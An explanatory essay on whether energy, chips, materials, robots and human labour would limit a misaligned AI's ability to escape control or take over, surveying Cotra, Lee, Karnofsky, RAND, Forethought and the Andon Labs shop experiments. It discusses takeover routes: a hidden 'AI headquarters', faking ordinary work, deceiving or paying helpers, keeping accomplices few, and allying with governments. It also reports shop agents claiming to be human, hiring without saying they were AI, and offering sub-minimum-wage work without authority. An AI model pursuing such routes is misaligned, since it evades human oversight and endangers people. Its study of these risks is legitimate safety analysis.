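# Physical chokepoints and AI control of production: energy, materials, machines and logistics as limits

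## What does it mean to say that physical resources limit an AI?

An artificial intelligence is software, but it runs on equipment that people have to build, power and repair. In the debate about whether advanced AI could escape human control, some researchers and commentators argue that this need for equipment would limit a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it) more than any lack of skill at programming or planning. The argument covers electricity, computer chips, raw materials, machines and transport. Its defenders mean different things by it, and evidence against one version often doesn't count against the others.

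A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. To do anything, it needs chips to compute on, a data centre to house and cool them, and a steady supply of electricity. With these it can produce text, code, designs and instructions, but making a physical object takes more resources. A model might design a better electric motor in minutes, but building the motor takes copper from a mine, steel from a mill, magnets, a factory full of machine tools, workers or robots to run the tools, and a lorry to collect the result. The chips that run the model also have to be manufactured. In Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR and a technology journalist, Cotra traces their production back to the quartz that miners dig up and that manufacturers turn into silicon and then into chips.

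Productive capacity means the power plants, mines, factories, machines, transport and labour that determine what can be made, and how much. Whoever controls it can decide what the factories make and can also deny others its use. An AI with a bank account could order ten thousand motors and so, in a sense, decide what a factory makes for a month. But it would not control the factory, because the owner could refuse its next order and the AI could not stop a hostile government from buying motors too.

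A bottleneck is the scarce input that sets the pace of a whole process, whoever owns it. A baker who owns one oven can bake only as many loaves as it holds, even if she hires someone else to knead dough. A chokepoint is an input whose supply a few actors control and could refuse to others. Mains water is a chokepoint because one company runs the pipes and can close the valve, but it is rarely a bottleneck for a household because there is plenty of it. Some inputs are both. Cotra describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck in making AI chips, and its factories are also a chokepoint because TSMC is a single company that could turn customers away.

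Economists have a stricter test for bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), following the economist Pascual Restrepo, counts a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Because of the condition about value, a task can be a bottleneck without capping output. For example, if output is the square root of computing multiplied by physical labour, and labour is fixed, output can still grow without limit as computing grows. Each doubling of output takes four times the computing, and an extra hour of labour becomes more and more valuable, so labour counts as a bottleneck. If every product instead needs a fixed amount of labour, output stops growing once all the labour is in use. How much physical resources would limit an AI depends a good deal on which of these economies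 is closer to the real one.

### Survival, speed and leverage

The survival claim is that an AI needs people to keep its hardware running. Power stations break down and chips wear out, and people make the repairs and replacements, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the arguments people make about AI risk, records one speaker's version: AI will become superintelligent before it becomes robust enough to do without human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. The claim would be false only if AI became what Cotra calls self-sufficient, with enough machines and industry to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Even if the claim is true, it may not be very comforting, because an AI that needs technicians has a reason to keep them alive but no obvious reason to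 keep them free or to keep anyone else alive.

The speed claim is that physical industry cannot grow as fast as software improves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. It estimates that robot technology improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency perhaps every one to four years. Developers can also run millions of copies of a model once they have trained it, whereas manufacturers would need years to make millions of robots even if they already had a perfect design.

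*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing that a given level of ability requires from the computing that the available infrastructure can support. The spare capacity when software first reaches human-level ability is the "physical headroom". In the paper's illustrative example, the requirement rises a hundredfold between human-level AI and superintelligence, while effective physical computing grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, which doubles it in a little under three years. Meeting the higher requirement then takes about eighteen years with no headroom, or about nine with a tenfold surplus at the start. Nobody has measured the hundredfold figure, and better algorithms would shrink it, so the example mostly shows how sensitive the delay is to the stock of chips already in data centres when software reaches human-level ability.

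Software is also less distinct from industry than it seems, because software research needs hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing among the possible limits on AI progress, since it is needed for experiments, for training and for running the AI systems that do the research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds investment, energy, suitable sites for data centres and rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics). It also gives the usual reply that AI could earn the money for more resources and find ways to use less of them.

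The speed claim would fail if automated industry eventually doubled as quickly as software improves, which Forethought thinks is possible. It would be irrelevant if existing factories already gave an AI everything it needed. *Why They Disagree* also records a more absolute argument, that the Earth does not hold enough energy and materials for a runaway AI. This argument gives little reassurance by itself, since an AI could do enormous damage using far less than the Earth holds.

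The leverage claim is that people can withhold what an AI needs, for example by cutting its power or refusing it chips and spare parts. This requires much more of people than the other claims do. They have to notice the threat, agree that it is one, together control the input, and keep refusing until the AI's stocks run out, while going without any work the AI was doing for them. The claim can fail in a particular case if even one seller keeps supplying the AI, or if the AI's stockpile outlasts the embargo.

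One of these claims can be true while another is false. An AI that held a hydroelectric dam and a data centre in a country whose army protected both might expand its industry by only two per cent a year, yet nobody outside could switch it off. If automated factories instead doubled in number every few months but relied on one chemical from one foreign plant, the leverage claim would be true even though the speed claim was false. An AI's dependence on people also does not necessarily give those people leverage, since they may not know whom they are working for or may be too frightened to stop. Evidence for one claim is therefore not enough to establish another. Slow factory construction, for example, might give people years to act without giving them any means of doing so.

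### Is intelligence the same thing as power?

All of this rests on a more general idea, that being clever is different from being able to get things done. In their influential essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide "intelligence" into capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's environment. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, dkalish argues that the main disagreement is over how capability relates to power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that more capable models will be more powerful, and on dkalish's reading Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that assumption.

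In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they apply the distinction to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, which is awkward because they present the framework as holding even in that case.

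Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also hard to apply to a hostile AI because many of the delays they describe are social. Users take time to change their habits, and institutions take longer. Air traffic control, in their example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra sums up another of Narayanan's points: developers of self-driving cars have to let them fail in real conditions to learn, and the public may not want to be test subjects. An AI that ignored regulators and public opinion would not wait for either, but it would still have to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving the problem of giving those systems the right goals, so their case on safety does not rest mainly on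 slow adoption.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but through a computer it can direct people, order materials and operate robots or laboratory equipment. Even so, he lists factors that would limit it and rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days. He thinks economists should ask what else is in short supply when intelligence is plentiful, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

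He lists five limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, and cells, for example, take time to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so a superb forecaster would see only slightly further ahead than a good one. People impose constraints through laws and habits. Physical laws also set limits, such as the minimum energy a computer must spend to erase a bit of information.

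Amodei wrote that list about an aligned AI, which he says would not want to break laws or harm people to get round an obstacle. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about dangers, uses the same definition of powerful AI for the systems that worry him, so it is reasonable to ask which limits a hostile version would face. Four of the five would apply unchanged. The constraints from humans would not, at least in the form he gives them, because he has in mind things like the rules for clinical trials, which a hostile AI could break. It would then face people who refuse to cooperate or who fight back, which makes the leverage claim relevant again.

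Amodei also does not think the limits will last. He writes that intelligence is tightly constrained at first but "increasingly routes around the other factors", except for physical laws. Some readers who discussed his essay on the forum LessWrong thought even this was too cautious. One asked how anybody could be confident that a bottleneck has no way round it, when AI systems might put more intellectual labour into the problem than civilisation has so far spent on any topic. That is a good question, but being unable to rule out a shortcut is not evidence that one exists, and it gives no indication of how many years the search would take.

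The best-known reply to this line of thought does not assume superhuman intelligence. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, starts from AI that can do roughly what a remote worker can do, and leaves aside why it might attack anyone. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Using an earlier report by Cotra, and assuming that the system arrives around 2036, Karnofsky estimates that the computing used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, which might take their number into the billions. Karnofsky writes that people on Earth should worry if that many skilled people on another planet set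 out to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Karnofsky accepts that if the AIs' intentions became obvious too soon, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. So the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safely. Human allies might rent it for them in their own names, out of greed or fear or because the AIs had deceived them. Or the AIs might use a company's own data centre as their base and fake the signs of ordinary work. If they already operated enough military drones, they might defend a piece of territory openly or make a deal with a government. From such a base they could earn money, build and recruit until an attack on it no longer looked worthwhile.

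The headcount is the less persuasive half of this argument. Several hundred million copies can run only on chips that somebody has already made and is powering, and the number of copies doesn't show how much they could build. In Amodei's air force example, a hundred million pilots would not make up for a shortage of planes. But Karnofsky's argument doesn't require the AIs to create an industry from nothing. He expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and putting it in charge of equipment, because doing so is profitable. If he is right about that, the speed claim barely weakens his argument, since companies will have built the capacity beforehand. The survival claim doesn't weaken it much either, because a takeover could leave plenty of people alive and working. He does have to overcome the leverage claim. His answer is the headquarters, for which he offers several possible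 routes without estimating how likely any of them is to work, and he calls that part of the essay "necessarily speculative".

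## Could an AI keep itself running without people?

No AI system today could keep itself running without people. The AIs in Karnofsky's essay have people work for them, but an AI that did without people altogether would need far more than a safe headquarters. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a test for self-sufficient AI based on what would happen if every human suddenly died. The AIs pass if their chips, factories and robots would let them keep copying themselves indefinitely.

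Just staying switched on would take constant work. Robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings, and eventually replace them. The AIs could fit more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, growth would require more mines, chip plants and power stations. In the long run, the AIs would also need new materials, protection against solar storms, and ways to manage the heat and pollution from their factories.

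An AI could have all the skills for this and still fail the test, because people might never have put it in charge of the equipment. If technicians still ran the power stations on the day everyone died, the AIs might not be able to build robots fast enough to replace them. Cotra counts this as a strength of her definition. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Much of her forecast depends on this. AI companies can hand over their own research quickly, but they don't own the mines or most of the power stations. Cotra answers that they could take over whatever parts of the supply chain were slow to automate. That would be expensive, and it might not shorten the wait for a new mine.

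In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring how close an industry is to running without people by how much its output would fall if they all left. In every major industry today, it would fall by 100 per cent. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase what farmers grow, but they would sit idle without farmers. In Cotra's terms, an industry reaches "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100 per cent, "parity" when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner only slows a computer down.

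Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, and she expects the production of AI, including chips and electricity, to reach it later. Adequacy is a low standard, because machines producing one per cent of today's output would meet it. Survival requires slightly more, because the machines would also have to make new chips at least as fast as the old ones failed.

### What would fail first?

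If everyone stopped work at once, the electricity supply would probably fail first. Gas-fired power stations store little gas and rely on a steady flow by pipeline. Coal-fired stations may have enough coal on site for weeks or months, but people have to look after the conveyors and boilers. Nuclear reactors hold enough fuel for a year or more, but their safety systems shut them down when something goes wrong, and operators then have to restart them. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel. But a grid also has to match supply to demand from second to second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, and human controllers correct larger ones by ordering power stations to produce more or less. When a large station stops and nothing makes up for the lost supply, protective switches disconnect lines and generators, which can black out a whole region. In online discussions of this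 scenario, guesses at how long the power would last range from days to months.

An AI could probably do the grid controllers' job, which is mostly reading screens and sending instructions. It could cut off empty cities and keep a small part of the grid running near a hydroelectric dam. But it couldn't clear a fallen tree from a power line or replace a burnt-out transformer without people or robots to do the work. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries wouldn't need the grid, and solar panels last for decades. So a general blackout would stop most of the world's AI, but not necessarily all of it.

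Most data centres have batteries for the first minutes of a power cut and diesel generators that can then run for hours or days before they need more fuel. Cooling matters almost as much as power, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If the pumps or fans stop, the chips overheat within minutes and shut down automatically to avoid damage.

The chips would fail more slowly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models) lasts about five to seven years. Suppose the mean life is six years, a working chip is equally likely to fail in any month regardless of age, and nobody makes any more. The share still working after t years is then e^(−t/6), or about 37 per cent after six years, 14 per cent after twelve and less than 4 per cent after twenty.

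These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If companies replace chips after five to seven years because better ones have come out, rather than because the old ones have broken, the chips could last much longer. With a mean life of thirty years, 82 per cent would still work after six years and 67 per cent after twelve. Chips that wear out with age, however, would mostly survive the first few years and then fail close together.

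If nothing could move parts between servers, the share of computing power lost would also be greater than the share of chips that failed. Many AI servers hold eight chips. If chips lasted six years on average, about 85 per cent of them would still work after one year, but only 26 per cent of servers would have all eight working. Software can work round a dead chip up to a point. Beyond that, a person or a robot has to open the servers and replace dead chips with working ones.

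An AI might also need fewer chips over time. At the six-year failure rate, the number of working chips halves about every four years, so if software efficiency doubled faster than that, the surviving chips could run a growing number of copies. At Forethought's estimate of a doubling every year or less, the 37 per cent of chips left after six years would do over twenty times as much work as the full stock did at the start. That figure is generous, because the AIs would have to do their research on a shrinking stock of chips and would eventually run out of improvements to find. An AI could also ration its hardware. If chips fail only while running, an AI that needed a tenth of its stock at any one time could store the rest and carry on for about sixty years.

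Some people think the argument that an AI would depend on people is overstated. An AI that outlived humanity would still have every chip, car, battery and solar panel on Earth, including new chips in warehouses, and might not have to make more for a long time. But it would need robots to collect and install all this, and the robots would break too. On average, each robot would have to build or restore at least one other before it failed for good, or the number of robots would eventually fall to zero. A robot that lasted for years could probably manage this by taking parts from broken machines, but one that needed a factory repair every week probably couldn't. Even with durable robots, the AI would have to get a chip plant working before the old stock ran out.

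### Why do Cotra and Lee disagree?

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably would within ten. She gave the same ten-year forecast in her debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk. Lee put the chance within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

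Much of the disagreement is about whether AI would have enough machines. Cotra says that Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He doubts that it would have enough machines to use them. Manufacturers already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra leans towards thinking that this is because of their software rather than their hardware. If she is right, better software could quite suddenly make robots of existing designs useful, including ones people had already bought.

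Lee thinks robot bodies are also a long way behind. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that engineers have the sensors to record what a hand feels, which they would need to collect training data for a robot. The usual answer is that robots might manage with different senses, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for seeing less well than people in some ways. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

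He worries more about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He replied that falling costs are predictable once mass production starts, but that nobody can predict when a robot will become reliable enough to be worth making. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week could not support a business. This objection matters even more in a world without people, because the robots would have to do the repairs.

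Lee's evidence comes from robots he has covered as a journalist. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects unreliable machines, the cost of maintenance staff and thin profits. Lee also says that Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, but that the remaining fraction took far longer than people expected. These cases are a fair warning against trusting demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence about chip plants, where, as Collier pointed out, the financial reward for automation seems much larger than in lunch delivery. Waymo's long delay was also mostly a software problem, and Cotra expects software to improve fastest.

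Lee wasn't sure that automating a chip plant would pay so well. He assumed that machines already did most of the routine work, and asked whether a plant would make chips any faster without people. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants, since demand from AI companies was already straining TSMC. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that the need for tacit knowledge, workers' unwritten practical know-how, was holding them back. In Taiwan, thousands of people know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

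A delay of decades would be a serious problem for an AI with no other source of chips. On the six-year assumption, it would have less than 4 per cent of its original stock after twenty years. Cotra gives two reasons why it might not take so long. Companies will train AI systems on the workers' know-how because it is profitable, and a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. A LessWrong commenter on the AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* goes further. He strongly doubts that people have any knowledge that a future AI couldn't recover, provided it knew that people had once had it and its senses and hands were at least as good as theirs. He may be right, but the experiments would still be slow, because a batch of advanced chips takes months to pass through a plant and an early mistake may not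 show until the end. Cotra's first reason is better, because the AI would learn while the workers were still there to correct its mistakes. Tacit knowledge is therefore a much bigger obstacle to an AI that loses its human workers suddenly than to one that has spent ten years working beside them.

The two also disagree about how many people an AI would still need just before it could do without them entirely. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might be enough if millions of machines did everything else. Lee thought it would take far more, at one point suggesting tens of millions, because the jobs that machines can't finish are scattered around the world. If an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, even if robots do 99 per cent of the work. Some of his other examples, such as running fibre-optic cables through crawl spaces, are jobs that an AI with no human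 customers might not need done. But Collier noted that it is hard to separate the industries that supply chips and power from the rest of the economy, and nobody in the debate had a list of what could safely be left out.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to estimate how many of them could die without affecting the AIs, and to track how that number changes. If it fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or frightened helpers could be enough to sustain an AI. Cotra and Lee would both also watch how fast manufacturers produce humanoid robots, and Lee would look especially at what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them. Steady progress with specialised machines wouldn't change his mind, because he expects them to leave a person doing the last one per cent of each job.

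Cotra's second reason for her shorter forecast is that a very capable AI might skip ordinary robots and develop small self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades.

### Would an AI have to wait before killing everyone?

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors who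 could rebuild the species.

They examined three methods: nuclear war, disease and heating the planet. They thought nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could be deadlier, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also heat the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and they concluded that enough of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

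Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer says extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and accepts that someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

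RAND includes the last requirement for a different reason than Cotra does. She argues that an AI that killed everyone too early would also destroy itself. The RAND team argues that it would fail to kill everyone, because it would lose power while there were still survivors to find. Losing power would stop even an AI that didn't care whether it survived. The team writes of the disease scenario that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

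The requirement fits the heating scenario less well. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep warming the planet after the AI had stopped. The Sociable lists large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the intention to cause extinction as the capabilities for this scenario, but not the ability to do without maintainers. The difficulty of making a few hundred million tonnes of gas unnoticed protects people in this case. The RAND team also found it unclear how AI would contribute to such a plan.

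Critics of the study object that it asks the wrong question. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that those who seize power seldom kill all the people they want to rule. It cites the Netherlands, whose nine million inhabitants surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the population. The comparison makes conquest look easier than it was, because a German army had already invaded and an AI would need a substitute for that army. But the general point is sound, and Cotra also thinks it plausible that AIs could control the world while still relying on people for physical work.

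According to one comment under the Observatory's post, people who have lost control will probably not get it back, so an AI in that position could take its time. It could let people build robots and chip plants for it. Its need for human maintainers would therefore delay human extinction without preventing it.

AI Impacts thinks an AI might give itself away by preparing to survive without people. Its post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who said that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts argues that if an AI caused that now, it would probably be killing itself too. To be confident of surviving, it would first have to practise every step of its own supply chain, and people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals.

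People might well notice the preparations and be pleased by what looked like commercial success. Visible preparations help only if people treat them as a danger sign. An AI that learnt to run a chip plant would be doing what its owners wanted, and if Cotra is right about the incentives, companies will compete to put AI in charge of every stage of production. AI Impacts warns people not to ask an AI to prove that it can rebuild itself from scratch, but a series of ordinary contracts to automate mines, power stations and factories could have the same result.

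Commenters on the LessWrong version of the post mostly thought that an AI able to kill everyone at once would also be able to foresee the problem. One expected that even for a greedy AI, keeping some people around, possibly for generations, would take the fewest resources and the least time. That is plausible for an AI that plans well and wants to last. AI Impacts admits that its argument wouldn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would have less reason to seek power.

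Another commenter was more worried about weaker systems, and compared the danger to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. He imagined an AI that could seize a large share of the world's computing, communications and power without planning for what came next. It might do enormous damage before it needed maintenance and found that the phones no longer worked and nobody was there to do the repairs. It would eventually shut down without human help, but too late to help the people it had harmed.

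## Could an AI control production through people and machines that already exist?

The main objection to the survival claim is that an AI that couldn't survive without human workers might keep them and tell them what to do. On this view, power stations and chip plants need people, but those people don't have to be in charge. AI-directed human labour is physical work that people do on an AI's instructions, whether or not they know the instructions come from an AI. To get this labour, an AI might pay or deceive workers, ally with a government or company that already employs them, or gradually be allowed to make the decisions. It might also take over robots and industrial controls that companies have already installed.

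### Can an AI hire people?

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have already hired people, though with a company's backing. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent named Luna in charge. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, internet access and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and took on staff. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm the same month, the agent in charge also did the hiring, reading CVs and interviewing candidates by phone (Fortune, 2026).

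Luna didn't tell its first two recruits at their interviews that their only boss would be an AI (SFist, 2026). This looks like carelessness, but a deceptive AI could leave out the same fact on purpose.

The shop grew out of an earlier experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how its model Claude managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the weeks of negative profit margins largely stopped and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic thinks one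 of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped little, since it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

Even the improved shopkeeper couldn't buy anything without asking a person. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It gave up when someone else pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

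Luna, which had more freedom, was $62,000 down after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. Rent of $7,500 a month would explain nearly half of that. Luna had also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was still losing money fast. The Stockholm café had taken in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left when AP (2026) reported on it in May. Its agent had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs, as quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

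These are poor results, but they show weak business sense more than an inability to get physical work done. People unlocked the doors, stocked the shelves and made the coffee. An AI with money from elsewhere wouldn't need the shop to make a profit. But the staff did more than follow orders. One of Luna's employees told the Times that she has to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation" because Luna forgets things. An AI running a secret project would lose much of that help, since its workers can't correct mistakes in a plan they don't know about.

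An AI might also persuade people to work for it or give it money. Researchers have repeatedly found that a conversation with an AI can shift the opinions people say they hold. But people may not act on their new opinions, so a better test would be whether an AI could get them to give away real money. Getting people to donate to a charity once still wouldn't show how often an AI could get them to work for a stranger for years or break the law, which are both much harder to do.

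### Could it keep its helpers in the dark?

Sceptics reply that people can refuse, that payments leave records, and that many helpers are hard to deceive for long. The shop experiments partly support the point about records. People at Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and helped with its permits, and the company legally employs Luna's staff. Without such a company, an AI would need a human accomplice or a firm registered under false pretences. Either would leave records, because banks have to identify their customers.

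Someone still has to check the records, though. A payment to a technician for replacing a pump looks the same whether a person or an AI ordered the pump. Small purchases could probably go unnoticed for years. A chip plant would be much harder to hide, because it would cost billions of dollars and involve lenders, planning officials and hundreds of suppliers.

Secrecy depends more on how many people know the truth than on how many help. Suppose each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the scheme in any year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that it stays secret for t years is 0.999^(nt). With a thousand people, this is about 37 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after five. With twenty people, it is still about 90 per cent after five years. The one in a thousand rate is only illustrative, and exposure might not lead to action if nobody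 believed the story. But an AI would do better with a few accomplices and a large workforce that thought it had an ordinary employer.

People who think they have an ordinary employer also have no reason to refuse. If Cotra is right that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people, an AI couldn't recruit that many in secret, but it would only need them to keep doing their jobs. Miners, electricians and chip engineers already do the work for employers who sell to AI companies for profit. Refusal becomes a serious obstacle once people learn what they are supporting and somebody asks them to stop.

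### Why would a government or company help?

A government already has territory, police, an army and the power to tax, and a large company may own the data centres. An AI that allied with either would not need to build a secret workforce, because its ally could give orders openly.

The fullest study of how AI could help a small group seize a country is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that check.

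Davidson and his colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might build a secret loyalty into a system that a government later trusted, and the system might pass that loyalty on to its successors. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at skills such as planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. The group might not need an army of robots, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of it.

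The study is mostly about people using obedient AI, so it is only indirect evidence about an AI with its own goals. But an army that bought an AI system would find it hard to tell whether the system was secretly loyal to its developer or secretly pursuing its own goal. A ruler who had replaced officers whose loyalty he doubted with machines would also have removed the people most likely to notice if the machines disobeyed him.

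But an allied ruler who controls the power supply can switch the AI off when it is no longer useful, and a sensible one would be wary of a partner cleverer than himself. The AI would have to make itself indispensable or hide that it was a partner at all. The ruler would still need human workers. AI officers might put down a strike at a power station, but they couldn't run the station without the strikers or robots to replace them. Rival governments could also cut off exports to the country, a risk that a hidden AI spread across many countries would avoid.

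In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth, and whether they could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial one. If they do have this advantage, the governments best placed to expand industry quickly might also be ones whose citizens find it hard to object.

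### What if people hand over the decisions?

An AI might never need to plot to control production, because people could give it authority for ordinary reasons. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can also vote or take their money elsewhere, but those rights are easier to defend when companies and governments need the people who hold them.

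As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more of this work, Kulveit and his colleagues expect competition to push people out. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A government that can tax AI companies depends less on its citizens' wages, much as some oil states have depended little on income tax. When people lose control in one area, they become more likely to lose it in another, since wealth buys political influence and laws then protect the wealth. No single AI has to seek power for this to happen. Eventually, people might be unable to change course even if most of them wanted to.

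The paper makes an argument about incentives and includes no experiment that could confirm it. Andon Labs has provided a small example of how the process might begin. In August 2026 it announced that its AI agent, Luna, had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Free Press Journal reports that Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its policies and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* adds that Luna, then running on Claude Opus 4.8, had offered a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

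People started the process and had the final say. But Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said that the lab would have intervened only if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that he saw no need to. That is reasonable supervision for one shop with three employees. A manager who received hundreds of such recommendations a day would probably read them less carefully, and might eventually be unable to explain the company's decisions. In the office experiment, Anthropic noticed that its staff gradually stopped trying to trick the shopkeeper, and that having an AI-run business in the building had become surprisingly normal.

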